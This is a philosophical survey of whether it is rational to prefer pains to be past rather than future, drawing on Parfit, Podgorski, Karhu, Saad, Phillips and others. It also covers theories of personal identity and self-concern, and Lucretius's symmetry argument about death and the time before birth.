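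Podgorski suggests that the dynamic view gives better support to *present bias*, the preference for having good experiences now. On several versions of the view, only present experiences are both real and felt. This doesn't justify Parfit's patient in preferring that his pain be in the past, because he isn't in pain now whichever operation is his.

A defender of future bias could drop the appeal to what exists and say that future pains matter more because they will happen, whereas past pains will not. The neutralist will ask why "will happen" should matter more than "did happen". Podgorski accepts that someone with enough faith in her intuitions might need no further answer, but points out that she then has no independent justification for future bias.

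Time travel creates another problem for the dynamic view. If a traveller about to leave for 1350 is right to dread the pain she will feel there, a theory about which dates are real cannot justify future bias. One could reply that she is wrong to dread it, or that some theories of time rule out time travel. But the dynamic view's justification for future bias is not strong enough to make us distrust her reaction.

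### Saad's case for earlier goods

Saad's *The Sooner the Better* uses the growing block to argue that, other things equal, we should prefer good events to happen earlier and bad events to happen later. This much less familiar view implies preferring good events in the past to equally good ones in the future.

He relies on a claim he calls *Amplification*, which says that, other things being equal, a good event is better and a bad event is worse the longer it will ultimately have existed. On the growing block theory, events remain in existence after they happen. Suppose time will last 100 days. If you eat a bowl of blueberries on day 10, that event will have existed for 90 days when time ends. If you wait until day 60, it will have existed for only 40. Amplification implies that the earlier bowl is better, even if both taste the same.

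Saad's argument does not require certainty about either claim. He imagines an oracle waking him on five mornings, each time with no memory of the last, to decide whether to eat blueberries now or later. On the first morning she tells him that the growing block theory and Amplification are true and that time is finite. She tells him less each morning, and by the fifth, nothing about time or value. He still thinks the growing block theory might be true, and he finds Amplification more plausible than the opposite claim, that existing longer makes a good event less good. He also considers what would follow if time were infinite. He concludes that eating early may be better and, as far as he can tell, is not worse, so he decides to eat the blueberries now.

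The shrinking block theory has the opposite implication, because on that theory later events exist for longer before they happen and disappear. Saad considers it less plausible than the growing block theory. We ordinarily think of the future as open and the past as settled, which fits the growing block better. Some cosmological models also imply that the past is much shorter than the future. On those models, events tend to gain more duration from being early on the growing block than from being late on the shrinking block.

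Podgorski objects that Amplification confuses existing for longer with occurring for longer. A two-hour headache contains more pain than a one-hour headache, but a one-hour headache contains only an hour of pain however long it remains in the block. Saad anticipates this objection and argues that if past events exist in the same way as present ones, and existing longer in the present adds value, then existing longer in the past should too. Podgorski answers that existing longer in the present matters only because the person then feels more pleasure or pain, and this seems right.

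Saad can still say that Amplification is slightly more likely than its opposite, which is all he needs. But he acknowledges that his argument does not come close to justifying a general discount rate. It supports a preference only when other things are equal, so it could not outweigh the nine-hour difference between Parfit's operations.

Saad's preference, like Garfield's, depends only on dates, whereas the student's attitude to her exams changes when they end. On the shrinking block theory, amplification would produce the same kind of fixed preference, with later goods counting for more. Saad gives other reasons to doubt that the shrinking block would justify the future bias people actually have. The preference it supports would favour the distant future over the near future, which people rarely do, and would apply equally to pleasures and pains, although people's bias varies between them.

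### Control over the future

We can affect the future but, leaving time travel aside, not the past. This doesn't explain why a pleasure should matter more when it is in the future. Podgorski points out that it doesn't generally seem reasonable to prefer a pleasure one can control to an identical one that one can't. People also prefer to have pleasures ahead of them whether or not they can control them. Similarly, future pain concerns people more than past pain even when they can't control it. Phillips imagines someone who is certain to be tortured this afternoon and can do nothing about it. The torture would concern her more than if it were already over.

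Control is more promising as an explanation of how future bias arose. According to *Bias Towards the Future*, several philosophers, including Maclaurin and Dyke, think that we evolved a rule of thumb to care less about the past because we cannot affect it. We can follow a rule of thumb even where it is no use, so we might also care more about future events that we cannot affect. Neutralists welcome this explanation because it does not imply that past pains matter less.

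A defender could reply that the rule is a good one to have, because someone who was as distressed by past pains as by future ones would suffer more and have less attention for things she could change. This may well be a reason to be future-biased, but it isn't the kind of reason Timeless was asking for. If someone offered you a prize for preferring to have your pains on Wednesdays, you would have a reason to acquire that preference, but it still wouldn't be any better for a pain to fall on a Wednesday.

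Future bias may also do little harm. The philosopher Dan Moller, quoted by Podgorski, argues that it concerns our attitudes and not our actions, because we can never choose between a past event and a future one. Other philosophers have described cases where it does affect choices. But even if Moller is right, a harmless preference can still be arbitrary. The preference of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays would be just as strange even if he never had to choose the day of an operation.

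### Emotions, agency and partiality

Dread seems appropriate when a pain is coming, and relief when it is over. Philosophers call an attitude *fitting* when its object merits it, as danger merits fear. If dread and relief are fitting, perhaps it is also fitting to prefer that a pain be past rather than future. Heathwood defends absolute future bias in a 2008 paper about fitting attitudes and welfare. Phillips also counts Antti Kauppinen among the philosophers who hold that future bias is at least permissible.

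It is difficult to justify the preference by appealing to the emotions. Timeless can agree that dread is an attitude to future events and nostalgia an attitude to past ones, but he will ask why sorrow about a past pain should be weaker than dread of a future one. If relief is fitting because past pain matters less, the argument assumes its conclusion. If relief is fitting for another reason, for example because the patient no longer has to prepare for the operation, it shows nothing about how much past pain matters.

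If absolute future bias is rational, it also follows that people do not always have to care about what is bad for them in proportion to how bad it is. Ten hours of surgery without anaesthetic are just as bad for a patient if they happened yesterday as if they will happen tomorrow, yet on this view he can reasonably be indifferent to them once they are over. A neutralist could treat this consequence as an objection, and a defender could accept it.

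Hoerl's connection between relief and planning suggests a defence based on agency. People who make plans need to attend to what is ahead, and it makes sense to stop attending to an event once it is over. But Timeless cares about his future as much as anyone, and he would prepare for next week's surgery just as carefully. He cares more about his past than most people do, but planning doesn't require caring less about the past. His regrets might distract him, but that would be another reason to find future bias useful.

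Dale Dorsey defends near bias by comparing it to partiality towards family and friends. We are allowed to give their interests extra weight, so he thinks we may also give extra weight to the stages of our own lives to which we have similar bonds. Podgorski finds that, applied to future bias, this argument seems to support the opposite preference, because we know our past selves better and may have reason to be grateful to them. He compares this with Thomas Douglas's argument that the best reasons for favouring our own children do not apply before they are born, because we cannot yet have the right relationship with them.

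Dorsey thinks deeply caring about someone may itself be a reason to give her interests more weight. A defender of future bias could say that we have such a reason to favour our future selves because we care more about them. Podgorski's reply to Dorsey also applies here. If caring about someone only means giving her interests more weight, people who favoured everyone with green eyes could justify their preference just by having it. If it means something like love, it is not obvious that we love our future selves more than our past ones.

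### Whether we can assess future bias at all

Phillips's claim that we cannot assess future bias rests on what people can imagine. On her view, we can assess someone's preference between two things only if they could, at least in principle, imagine both adequately and judge on that basis which is better. She gives the example of a preference between sitting on a round square and standing on a round triangle, which may fail this test.

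In Phillips's main case, a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. Phillips argues that to judge how enjoyable the past holiday would be for you, you have to imagine it from the inside, and therefore as happening now. But if you are future-biased, you prefer the future holiday because the wonderful one is past, so you also have to imagine the wonderful one as past. You cannot coherently imagine it as both present and past at once.

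She considers several ways around the problem. You could compare two whole lives, each containing one of the holidays, without imagining yourself at any particular time. But then neither holiday is past or future for you, and you would choose the life with the better one. You could try to imagine both options from your actual present, but your past does not contain the wonderful holiday. You could also imagine yourself now in a life that did contain it. But you might then imagine only remembering the holiday, and so compare a future pleasure with a vague memory. The magician offered you the holiday itself, which you would have had even if you had since forgotten it.

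If Phillips is right, future bias is neither rational nor irrational, so one can condemn near bias without explaining why future bias is rational, and the parity argument is no longer a problem. But it would also follow that Parfit's patient is not rational to hope that the operation is already over, and Phillips acknowledges that some readers may reject her conditions rather than accept this.

They can do so by denying that the patient needs to imagine everything at once. He can imagine the surgery as present to judge how bad it is, and separately believe that it happened yesterday. His preference can depend on both. Phillips objects that switching between two imagined points in time leaves out the fact that the experience is past. But the patient can believe that the experience is past without imagining it as past, just as someone can imagine living in a house while believing that it costs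 too much.

Phillips's treatment of near bias raises another doubt. She accepts that a similar argument would probably apply to near-biased preferences, so she proposes defining near bias as acting to bring about an experience because it is nearer. But her argument about future bias relied partly on the claim that people can prefer an experience because of some feature only if they represent that feature adequately. If people can act because an experience is nearer without meeting this condition, it is unclear why they can't prefer an experience because it is in the future.

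### Podgorski's verdict

Podgorski concludes that neither theories of time nor our relationships to our past and future selves convincingly justify future bias. His conclusion covers Karhu's proposal that our future experiences depend on our present mental states in a way that our past experiences do not. Future bias, much like Garfield's dislike of pain on Mondays, is therefore permissible if something like Hume's view is right and otherwise hard to defend. Podgorski finds no strong argument that any of these biases is rationally required.

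A defender can reply that some reasons have no deeper explanation, and that the pastness of a pain may be one of them. She then has to explain why we should trust her intuition that past pains matter less, but not the intuition of the man who thinks pains on future Tuesdays don't matter. She could point out that most people share her intuition after thinking about it and hardly anyone shares his. This agreement is some evidence for her view, but weaker evidence if evolution would have given us the intuition whether or not it was true.

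Podgorski allows this kind of reply, and suggests that we could also run the arguments in reverse. Someone who is very confident that the patient's hope is reasonable could treat that as evidence for a theory that permits it, even a controversial one. If she chooses Hume's theory, she must also accept that neither Timeless nor the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is making a mistake.

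## Why care about one's own future at all

Neither the nature of time nor our power over the future gave Timeless a good reason to mind past pain less. But in looking for one, we assumed that people have reason to care specially about their own pains. Philosophers call this special concern *self-concern*. If we knew what justifies it, we could check whether the same thing justifies caring more about our future than our past.

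Sidgwick (1907) raised the question in *The Methods of Ethics* while comparing egoism, the view that each person should pursue her own happiness, with utilitarianism, the view that she should pursue everyone's. Egoists ask why they should give up their own happiness for a stranger's. Sidgwick thought they then had to explain why anyone should give up a pleasure today for a greater one later, or care more about her own future feelings than about other people's. He found this especially hard for followers of Hume, for whom a self is only a series of connected experiences, because it isn't obvious why one part of the series should care about another part rather than about a different series.

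### Hazlitt on memory and imagination

William Hazlitt, better known as an essayist and critic, had asked much the same question in *An Essay on the Principles of Human Action* (1805). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Hazlitt*, the central idea came to him at sixteen or seventeen, while reading Baron d'Holbach's arguments for self-love.

Hazlitt argued that nobody has a built-in interest in her own future that she lacks in other people's. On his account, I know my present feelings through sensation and my past ones through memory, and I can't feel or remember anyone else's. But my future feelings don't exist yet, so they can't affect me as my past and present ones do. I can only imagine them, and I use the same imagination to think about other people's future feelings.

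One of Hazlitt's examples is a child who once burnt himself and is now in danger from the fire again. The child remembers the first burn, but to fear the next one he has to imagine a later self who will feel it. Hazlitt thought that a child who could do this could also imagine another child's burn. Someone might reply that the child has an interest in the later pain because he will be the one to feel it. Hazlitt answered that this only shows that he *will* have an interest in it, not that he has one now.

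Hazlitt accepted that people favour their own futures, but thought they learned to. In his view, we picture our own feelings more vividly than other people's because we know from experience what ours are like, and habit explains the rest of the preference. He wanted to show that concern for others is as natural as concern for oneself.

Hazlitt's contrast between remembering the past and imagining the future supports the opposite of future bias. If self-concern followed memory and sensation, a person would have a closer interest in yesterday's pain than in tomorrow's. Hazlitt did not tell people to dwell on the past, because he thought action could only aim at the future. The contrast also disappears in Parfit's hospital case, because the patient has amnesia and can only imagine both the past operation and the future one.

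Hazlitt's argument also seems to require that a fact affect us before it can give us a special reason. But a doctor has a reason to vaccinate children against an illness they would otherwise catch in ten years, even though the illness doesn't affect her today. If a future event can give her that reason, perhaps the fact that a future pain will be mine can give me a special reason to care about it.

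### Identity

On the simplest account of self-concern, I should care about tomorrow's patient simply because he will be me. This account can't justify caring more about the future than the past, because identity is symmetric, meaning that if A is identical to B, then B is identical to A. So if identity gives Parfit's patient a reason to care about the person who will have surgery this afternoon, it gives him just as much reason to care about the person who had surgery yesterday.

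Karhu points out that identity holds in both directions even if it consists in a one-directional link, such as memory. A woman remembers what she did as a girl, but the girl doesn't remember what the woman will do. Still, if remembering someone's experiences is enough to make a person identical to her, then being remembered in this way by a later person is enough to make one identical to that person. In general, if a link is necessary or sufficient for identity, so is its reverse.

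### Division

Many philosophers think identity isn't what justifies self-concern, because of a case that David Wiggins introduced in 1967 and Parfit made famous. Surgeons separate the two halves of a man's brain and transplant each half into a body without a brain. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories and character and convinced that he is the original man. In Karhu's version, the original man is called Wholly, and the two who wake up are called Lefty and Righty.

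Wholly can't be identical to both Lefty and Righty, because then they would be identical to each other, and they are two people in two beds. Saying he is only one of them would be arbitrary, since each has an equal claim. So he seems to be neither. If self-concern required identity, Wholly would have no more reason to care about Lefty and Righty than about anyone else, and he should regard the operation much as he regards death.

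But suppose a stroke had destroyed one half of his brain and surgeons had transplanted only the other. Most people would say that Wholly had survived and should care about the survivor as he cares about himself. Karhu asks us to imagine that Wholly expects this, and expects the survivor to be in agony straight after the operation. Then he learns that both halves will survive. This hardly seems to make the agony less bad for him. Parfit concluded that division is about as good as ordinary survival, and so that identity isn't what matters.

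Hazlitt had used a similar case. He asked whether, if God made many copies of him, they would all equally be him, and which of them his self-interest would then concern. Martin, Barresi and Giovannelli (1998), in *Fission Examples in the Eighteenth and Early Nineteenth Century Personal Identity Debate*, found that philosophers already knew about division cases in the eighteenth century, and that by the end of that century some had suggested that identity is not what matters in survival. Philosophers then forgot the discussion.

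Parfit thought that what matters is *psychological connectedness* and *psychological continuity*. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that she later carries out, or a trait that lasts. It comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being ten and share few of the aims she had then, so she is only weakly connected to the girl she was. But she is strongly connected to herself as she was yesterday, and yesterday she was strongly connected to herself as she was the day before, and so on back to the girl. Wholly has both relations to Lefty and to Righty, which is why Parfit thought Wholly had so little to fear.

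Individual psychological links have a direction, since a woman can remember on Friday what she did on Monday, but not the reverse. The total number of links between the two days is the same, though, whichever day we start from. Podgorski adds that we share beliefs, values and memories with our recent past selves about as much as with our near future selves. He therefore doubts that connectedness can justify future bias.

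There are exceptions. Someone who had a religious conversion last month, and expects no further change, is more closely connected to herself a year from now than to herself a year ago. The reverse is true of someone in the early stages of dementia. If concern should follow connectedness, the convert should care more about her future, and the person with dementia more about her past. But neither case justifies the preference of Parfit's patient, who is comparing yesterday with this afternoon. People don't normally change enough in a day to make ten hours of pain matter less than one. And if connectedness weakens at the same rate in both directions, discounting in proportion to it would make a person care less about both the distant past and the distant future.

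### Projects and friends

John Perry opens *The Importance of Being Identical* (1976) with an example. You hear that a truck will hit someone tomorrow, and you feel sorry for that person. Then you learn that it will hit you. Perry asks why this extra fact makes such a difference. He answers that we have projects, and that the person most likely to carry them out tomorrow is nearly always the person who has them today. On this view, identity matters because of what usually comes with it. Bernard Williams has a related idea, that some desires give a person a reason to go on living.

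People's projects give them a reason to care more about their future than their past. A novelist who has written half a book needs her future self to write the rest. She may be glad that her past self wrote the first half, but whatever happened to her then has already had its effect on the book.

Perry's account explains why the novelist should care about her future self's health and abilities better than it explains why she should care about her pain. An hour of surgery this afternoon would barely delay the novel, but she would still dread it. Someone who expects to die tonight has no projects left to carry out in person, but still has reason to fear a painful death. A defender could say that we need a general habit of caring about our future selves, because pain so often interferes with what we want to do, and that the habit persists even when pain interferes with nothing. But neutralists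 already explain future bias as a useful habit that we apply too widely, so this defence would give them no reason to change their minds.

Jennifer Whiting compares self-concern to friendship in *Friends and Future Selves* (1986). We care about our friends for their own sake, even though we are not identical to them. She thinks we can care about our future selves in the same way. She also thinks this concern is part of what makes a later person one's future self, much as concern for each other is part of what makes two people friends. For example, a student who learns a language for the sake of the person she will be at forty strengthens the links between her present and future selves.

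Whiting's comparison of our future selves to friends treats the future differently from the past in one respect, since only a future self can benefit from what we do now. A woman can't help the child she was at ten. But friendship doesn't give us a reason to stop minding a friend's suffering once it is over. Parfit was still distressed about his mother's pain after he learned that she had died. If we cared about our past selves as we care about friends, we would mind our own forgotten agonies more than most people do. So although the comparison explains why we should plan for our future selves, it seems to support neutrality between past and future pain.

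### Time-relative interests

Jeff McMahan's account, as Karhu describes it, makes room for concern of different strengths. How much reason a person now has to care about an event depends both on how good or bad it will be for the one who experiences it and on how strongly that person is related to her now. McMahan calls an interest that depends on both a *time-relative interest*. For example, suppose that a holiday at eighty would be worth 10 to a woman, and that the relation between her now and her at eighty holds to degree 0.3. If we multiply the two, she now has a reason of strength 3 to care about it. (The numbers are invented.)

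Karhu gives two cases in support. Many people believe that each of us was once a foetus. When a foetus dies, it loses more good life than anyone who dies later, but most people don't think its death is a terrible tragedy for the foetus. Most people also think that someone who gradually develops severe dementia continues to exist. But a healthy woman may feel that she has less reason to care about what will happen to her once she has lost most of her memories and her personality. In both cases the earlier and later individuals are identical, but the relation that justifies self-concern holds only weakly between them.

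McMahan bases the relation that gives us reason to care about our past and future selves at least partly on physical and functional continuity in certain parts of the brain. That continuity is the same in both directions between any two times, so the account as it stands doesn't favour the future. Still, nothing in it requires the relation to be symmetric. Philosophers who defended future bias had mostly tried to show that a pain is less bad once it is past. Karhu suggests arguing instead that we are less strongly related to our past selves than to our future ones. We could then have less reason to care about a past pain now, even if it was just as bad for the person who had it.

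### Anticipation

Hazlitt thought we imagine our own futures and other people's in the same way. David Velleman's *Self to Self* (1996) suggests a reply. I can imagine being Napoleon, seeing a battle through his eyes, but that doesn't make Napoleon me. My memory of a battle, however, would come from the point of view of the person who was there. Velleman thinks anticipation is like memory in reverse. When I anticipate tomorrow's surgery, I picture it from the inside and expect the person who undergoes it to remember having anticipated it. I can imagine a stranger's surgery just as vividly, but she won't receive my expectations through memory.

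We can anticipate only the future, so anticipation does distinguish our relation to our future selves from our relation to our past selves. But on Velleman's account, memory gives us a similar inside view of the past. In Parfit's version without amnesia, the patient has an inside view of both his past and future pain, and he still hopes that the longer ordeal is behind him. So an inside view can't be enough to explain his preference, and we would need to know why anticipating a pain should matter more than remembering it. The obvious difference is that anticipating pain makes us afraid, but fear justifies the preference no better than dread and relief did.

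Raymond Martin, in *Self-Concern* (1998), is more interested in how people relate to their futures than in what would justify relating to them that way. He describes how we identify with a future person by expecting to have her experiences and treating them as our own. We can identify with someone who isn't us, so Wholly could identify with Lefty. People identify with their past selves too, as when someone is ashamed of what she did at school. But shame about the past differs from expecting an experience, and on Martin's approach, which of these attitudes people have is partly a psychological question. Someone who identified with her past as strongly as Timeless does would be unusual, but showing that she was making a mistake would take a further argument.

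### One division under three theories

A single case makes the differences between these accounts easier to see. Suppose Wholly has an hour of pain on Monday. Surgeons divide him that night, and Lefty and Righty wake up on Tuesday. Each of them will have an hour of pain on Wednesday. The table shows how much self-interested reason Wholly and Lefty have to care about these pains, according to three of these accounts.

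| Whose concern, and about what | Identity | Connectedness and continuity | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly on Monday, about Lefty's pain on Wednesday | none, since Lefty isn't Wholly | about as much as about his own future pain | some, if the pain would stop Lefty carrying out Wholly's projects |
| Lefty on Tuesday, about Wholly's pain on Monday | none, since Wholly isn't Lefty | about as much as Wholly had about Lefty's | none, since it can no longer affect what Lefty does |
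| Lefty on Tuesday, about Righty's pain on Wednesday | none, since Righty isn't Lefty | none, since neither's mental states came from the other's | some, since Righty still shares Lefty's projects |

If identity is what matters, the answer is the same in every case, and most people find it hard to accept in the first. Connectedness avoids that problem, but it implies that Lefty should mind Monday's pain as much as Wholly minded Wednesday's, so it supports neutrality. Only the theory about projects treats the past and future pains differently. Oddly, it also implies that Righty's pain matters to Lefty because Righty might have finished their book, and that both pains matter less to Wholly because either man could finish it without the other.

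### Dependence

Karhu proposes a relation that favours the future without depending on projects. He starts with a case called Vaporisation-Replacement, in which you learn that something will vaporise you in your sleep tonight and that, by pure chance, an exact duplicate of you will then appear in your bed. Nothing about the duplicate depends on you. To many people this seems much closer to death than to ordinary survival, although someone with your character and apparent memories will get up tomorrow and live your life.

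Most accounts of self-concern require a causal connection between you and your future self. Your mental states tomorrow must depend on your mental states today, or your brain tomorrow must develop from the one you have now. A duplicate may resemble you, but without that connection you have no reason, on these accounts, to look forward to its life as your own.

Karhu then reverses the case. You learn that you are the duplicate, and that the person whose childhood you seem to remember vanished last night. He expects this to be unsettling, but far less so than the original news. On the usual view, which he calls the *Two-Directional View*, a chain of causes between you and another person can support self-concern whichever way it runs. In the first case you lose your connection to a future, and in the second you find that you never had one to a past. On Karhu's *One-Directional View*, only chains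 leading forward count, so you should care about later people whose states depend on yours, but not about earlier people whose states yours depend on. The duplicate has therefore not lost anything she had a self-interested reason to want.

The second case is not independent evidence, because Karhu attributes the milder reaction to future bias. He also recognises that his view seems to recommend absolute future bias, since no chain leads from the present to the past. That goes further than most people's preferences. He offers two ways to soften it. A person might still sympathise with her past self, as she would with a close friend, even without a self-interested reason to care about her. Or the concern relation could hold more weakly towards the past. But Karhu admits that a defender who says this without identifying anything one-directional in the relation comes close to arguing in a circle.

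Karhu's proposal also explains why our concern for our own past might differ from our concern for other people's. My own later stages depend on me in a way that no past, present or future stage of another person does, so I have no special reason to favour someone else's future over her past. This fits Parfit's distress about his mother. If past pain mattered less because of the nature of time, by contrast, it should matter less whoever had it. The surveys Karhu cites suggest that many people favour the future for others too, which would weaken this advantage of his proposal. He replies that they may be responding to what those others would want for themselves.

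Podgorski accepts that dependence differs between past and future, but can't see why the difference should matter. My present mental states cause those of my future self, just as those of my past self caused mine, and it is unclear why being a cause should justify more concern than being an effect. Someone who thinks connectedness matters can say that a closely connected future self is in a sense "more me". Karhu can't say this about future selves in general, because my past self is me just as much.

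Podgorski also compares a person's relations to her past and future with his own relations to his teachers and students. He caused some of his students' beliefs, and his teachers caused some of his. That doesn't seem a good reason to put his students' interests before his teachers'. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since a person's later mental life depends on her present one much more intimately than a student's beliefs depend on a teacher's. But her present mental life depends just as intimately on her past, so greater intimacy would not explain why only the relation to her future counts.

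One could answer that we should care about our own future because we are responsible for what we cause. If I leave broken glass on a path, I should be concerned about whoever walks there next. But this is a moral reason, and it applies to strangers as much as to my future self. It also covers only what I can affect, whereas people dread pains they can't prevent. And we sometimes owe something to people who influenced us, such as a teacher, so causal ties can also give us reason to care about the past.

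### Karhu's argument from division

Karhu gives a separate argument that the concern relation is one-directional. It uses Wholly, Lefty and Righty, and doesn't appeal to future bias.

1. Just after the division, Wholly's relation to Lefty and to Righty is strong enough for full self-concern. He should care about their pains as he would about his own.
2. If someone should have full self-concern for another person, he should give about as much weight to that person's self-interested reasons as that person should.
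3. Suppose the relation is symmetric. Then Lefty should have full self-concern for Wholly.
4. Wholly has strong self-interested reason to care about Righty's coming pain. So Lefty should care about Righty's pain about as much as his own.

Karhu finds this absurd. If Lefty learns that either he or Righty is about to be in agony, he surely has far more self-interested reason to hope it will be Righty. Karhu therefore rejects the assumption that the relation is symmetric. Making the relation stronger towards the past wouldn't help, because Lefty would then still have full self-concern for Wholly. So if the other premises are true, the asymmetry has to favour the future.

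The first premise relies on the idea that a relation between two people doesn't become weaker because one of them has the same relation to someone else. This idea also lets Karhu extend his conclusion to people who never have the operation. If Righty's existence doesn't affect how Lefty is related to Wholly, then an ordinary person should be related to her past self in the same one-directional way.

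The second premise is more doubtful. It can only mean that Wholly should take on *at least* the reasons Lefty has. If their reasons had to match exactly, Wholly's full concern for Righty would require Lefty to have full concern for Righty, and we would reach the absurd result without assuming symmetry. The weaker reading is natural enough, since caring about someone means sharing her concerns without giving up one's own.

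Even on that reading, the premise requires full concern to carry over from one person to the next, so that if Lefty should care fully about Wholly, and Wholly about Righty, then Lefty should care about Righty. A neutralist can deny this. Being someone's neighbour is symmetric, but my neighbour's other neighbour need not be mine. Similarly, Lefty could mind every pain Wholly had, as part of the history that led to him, without taking on Wholly's concern for Righty, whose life has separated from Lefty's. Karhu would find it strange for Lefty to care fully about Wholly yet ignore something Wholly had every reason to fear. But a person can regret what she suffered as a child without still wanting what the child wanted for the future.

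Even if Karhu is right about the premise, his argument doesn't show how much weaker our concern for the past should be. The second premise applies only when someone should have *full* self-concern for another person, so the absurd result no longer follows if Lefty's concern for Wholly is somewhat less than full. Parfit's patient needs a much larger difference, because his hope makes sense only if past pain counts less than a tenth as much as future pain.

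## Death and the time before birth

Only a strong future bias would lead Parfit's patient to hope for the ten-hour operation. When people compare whole stretches of life, a much milder bias can change which life they hope for. Future bias may also explain why most people mind that they will die but hardly anyone minds not having been born sooner.

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether a fixed number of years should fall in a person's past or in her future. The second is whether, if her life could be longer, the extra years should come before the date she was born or after the date she will die.

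### Placing a fixed number of years

Suppose you wake in hospital with temporary amnesia. The nurse tells you that either you have lived 60 years and have 20 to come, or you have lived 20 and have 60 to come. Every year is equally good, and your memories will soon return. You will live 80 years in either case, so if you are temporally neutral, you don't care which is true. If you give a past year weight w and a future year weight 1, the two lives are worth 60w + 20 and 20w + 60. The second is worth more whenever w is below 1, so even a slight future bias makes you hope you are 20.

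Now suppose you have either lived 70 years and have 10 to come, or lived 20 and have 50 to come. The first life is ten years longer. If a past year is worth w times as much as a future year, the lives are worth 70w + 10 and 20w + 50. You should then hope for the shorter life if 50w is less than 40, that is, if w is below 0.8.

| Weight of a past year | 70 lived, 10 to come | 20 lived, 50 to come |
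|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 52 |
| 0 | 10 | 50 |

This is a hard case for neutralists, since a neutral person would be pleased to learn that she was 70 and had ten years left. But absolute future bias also has strange results. Someone who gives the past no weight would rather be 20 and die at 31 than be 70 and die at 80, because she would have 11 years left instead of ten.

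Readers may struggle to imagine the years as equally good. They may picture the 20-year-old as healthier, or the 70-year-old as someone with children she loves. The type of amnesia also matters. *Lucretian Puzzles* (Rabenberg 2021) describes a patient with total amnesia who is either 40 with 40 years left to live or 50 with 30 left, and who hopes to be 40. If her memories are gone for good, she has lost many of her links to her past, so someone who thinks concern should depend on psychological connectedness could share her hope without being future-biased. On McMahan's account of time-relative interests, her hope would be weaker, because a person is only loosely related to herself forty years from now.

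People seem to care how much life is behind them when the amount ahead is the same. Yi (2011), in *Brueckner and Fischer on the Evil of Death*, reports a case of McMahan's in which a patient with temporary amnesia is either 40 or 60 and has about a month to live. Yi expects him to hope that he is 60, because he would probably have accomplished more. McMahan supports this with a remark by the writer Harold Brodkey, who was dying of AIDS and said he would not give up what he had written to be free of the disease. These examples are evidence against absolute future bias about achievements, but they don't show that people also want more past pleasure.

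### Placing extra years

Suppose a woman is 30 and will die at 80. She could have had ten more years in either of two ways.

| Life | Years lived | Years to come | Total | Value to her now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual life | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30w + 50 |
| Death ten years later | 30 | 60 | 90 | 30w + 60 |
| Birth ten years earlier | 40 | 50 | 90 | 40w + 50 |

Suppose a woman values each future year of her life at 1 and each past year at w. Dying ten years later would then add 10 to the value of her life, and being born ten years earlier would add 10w. If she is neutral between past and future, she should welcome both equally, and if she is at all future-biased, she should prefer the later death. She should be indifferent to an earlier birth only if w is zero. At a weight of 0.5, being born ten years earlier would be worth as much to her as dying five years later, and hardly anyone regrets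 their date of birth that much. A moderate future bias therefore can't fully explain why people don't mind having been born when they were.

In *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, Mitsis imagines that you believe you are 30 and then learn that an adoption agency got your age wrong. If you are really 31, you have already had a year more than you thought. Mitsis thinks most people would feel robbed of a year rather than lucky.

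This reaction could answer either question. If you expect to die at 80 whatever your age is now, the discovery moves a year from your future to your past, and any future-biased person should be sorry. If the date of your death stays the same, the discovery adds a year to your life, and only someone with absolute future bias should be indifferent. People who feel robbed are presumably making the first assumption, so their disappointment doesn't show how they feel about an extra year in the past.

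### Lucretius's mirror

The puzzle about birth and death comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who presented the philosophy of Epicurus in *On the Nature of Things* in the first century BCE. Epicurus held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, pain is the only thing bad in itself, and death ends all experience. Lucretius asks us to look back at the endless time before we were born, which was nothing to us. He calls it a mirror in which nature shows us the time after our death.

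Cyr, in *Prenatal and Posthumous Nonexistence*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. Not existing before birth isn't bad for the person who is later born.
2. There is no relevant difference between not existing before birth and not existing after death.
3. So death isn't bad for the person who dies.

"Death" here means being dead. Everyone agrees that dying can be painful.

Another version is about our attitudes. We look back on the time before our birth without distress, and the conclusion is that we should think about the time after our death in the same way. This goes further than the claim that being dead won't hurt, because someone can accept that claim and still be distressed at the prospect of her life ending.

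Warren (2001), in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, argues that Lucretius gave only the version about being dead. In one passage, Lucretius says we felt no pain when Carthage went to war and nobody knew who would rule the world, and we will feel nothing after we die. Warren points out that the verbs are in the past and future tenses, so they don't describe how we feel now. He admits that the mirror passage is less clear. Mitsis thinks it does concern our present attitudes, and reads Lucretius as arguing that we don't really value the length of our lives, since otherwise we would mind the years missing from the beginning as much as those missing from the end.

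Modern philosophers have mostly found the version about attitudes more interesting. Warren's version adds little to Epicurus's earlier claim that nothing can be good or bad for someone who no longer exists to feel it.

### The deprivation account

Most philosophers who think death is bad for the person who dies accept the *deprivation account*, which says that death is bad because it takes away good life the person would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel's "Death" (1970) is its best-known modern statement. On this account, even a painless death can be bad. If a woman dies at 30 and would otherwise have had fifty more good years, her death is bad for her because she loses those years.

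Mitsis notes that Cicero made a similar complaint about Epicurus, arguing that if pleasure makes us happy, a longer life should make us happier, and death should be bad because it shortens our lives. Epicurus held that infinite time contains no more pleasure than finite time, if we measure the limits of pleasure by reason. Someone who believes this can treat the past and future alike without regretting a late birth or an early death. But most hedonists think that two happy years contain more pleasure than one.

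The deprivation account seems to imply that late birth is bad too. If being born earlier would have given the woman ten more good years, then she lost those years just as she would lose ten years by dying earlier. Cyr quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman's suggestion that we accept this and try to see late birth as bad. Cyr finds that even less plausible than the claim that death is harmless. Neutralists should find Feldman's suggestion easier to accept, because they already think that most people care too little about the past.

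### Whether anyone could have been born earlier

Nagel replies in "Death" that we don't lose anything by being born late. If a man hadn't died when he did, he would have gone on living. But someone born much earlier than he was would have been a different person, so he didn't miss the years before his birth. Nagel allows an exception for premature birth.

Even if a person has to come from a particular egg and sperm, it doesn't follow that she couldn't have been born much earlier, as Nagel claims. Cyr uses a case of John Martin Fischer's in which a clinic freezes a fertilised egg and thaws it many years later. The clinic could have thawed it sooner, and then the same person would have been born sooner. To defend his claim, Nagel would have to say that the date at which a person begins to exist is essential to her, which is much harder to believe than the claim about egg and sperm.

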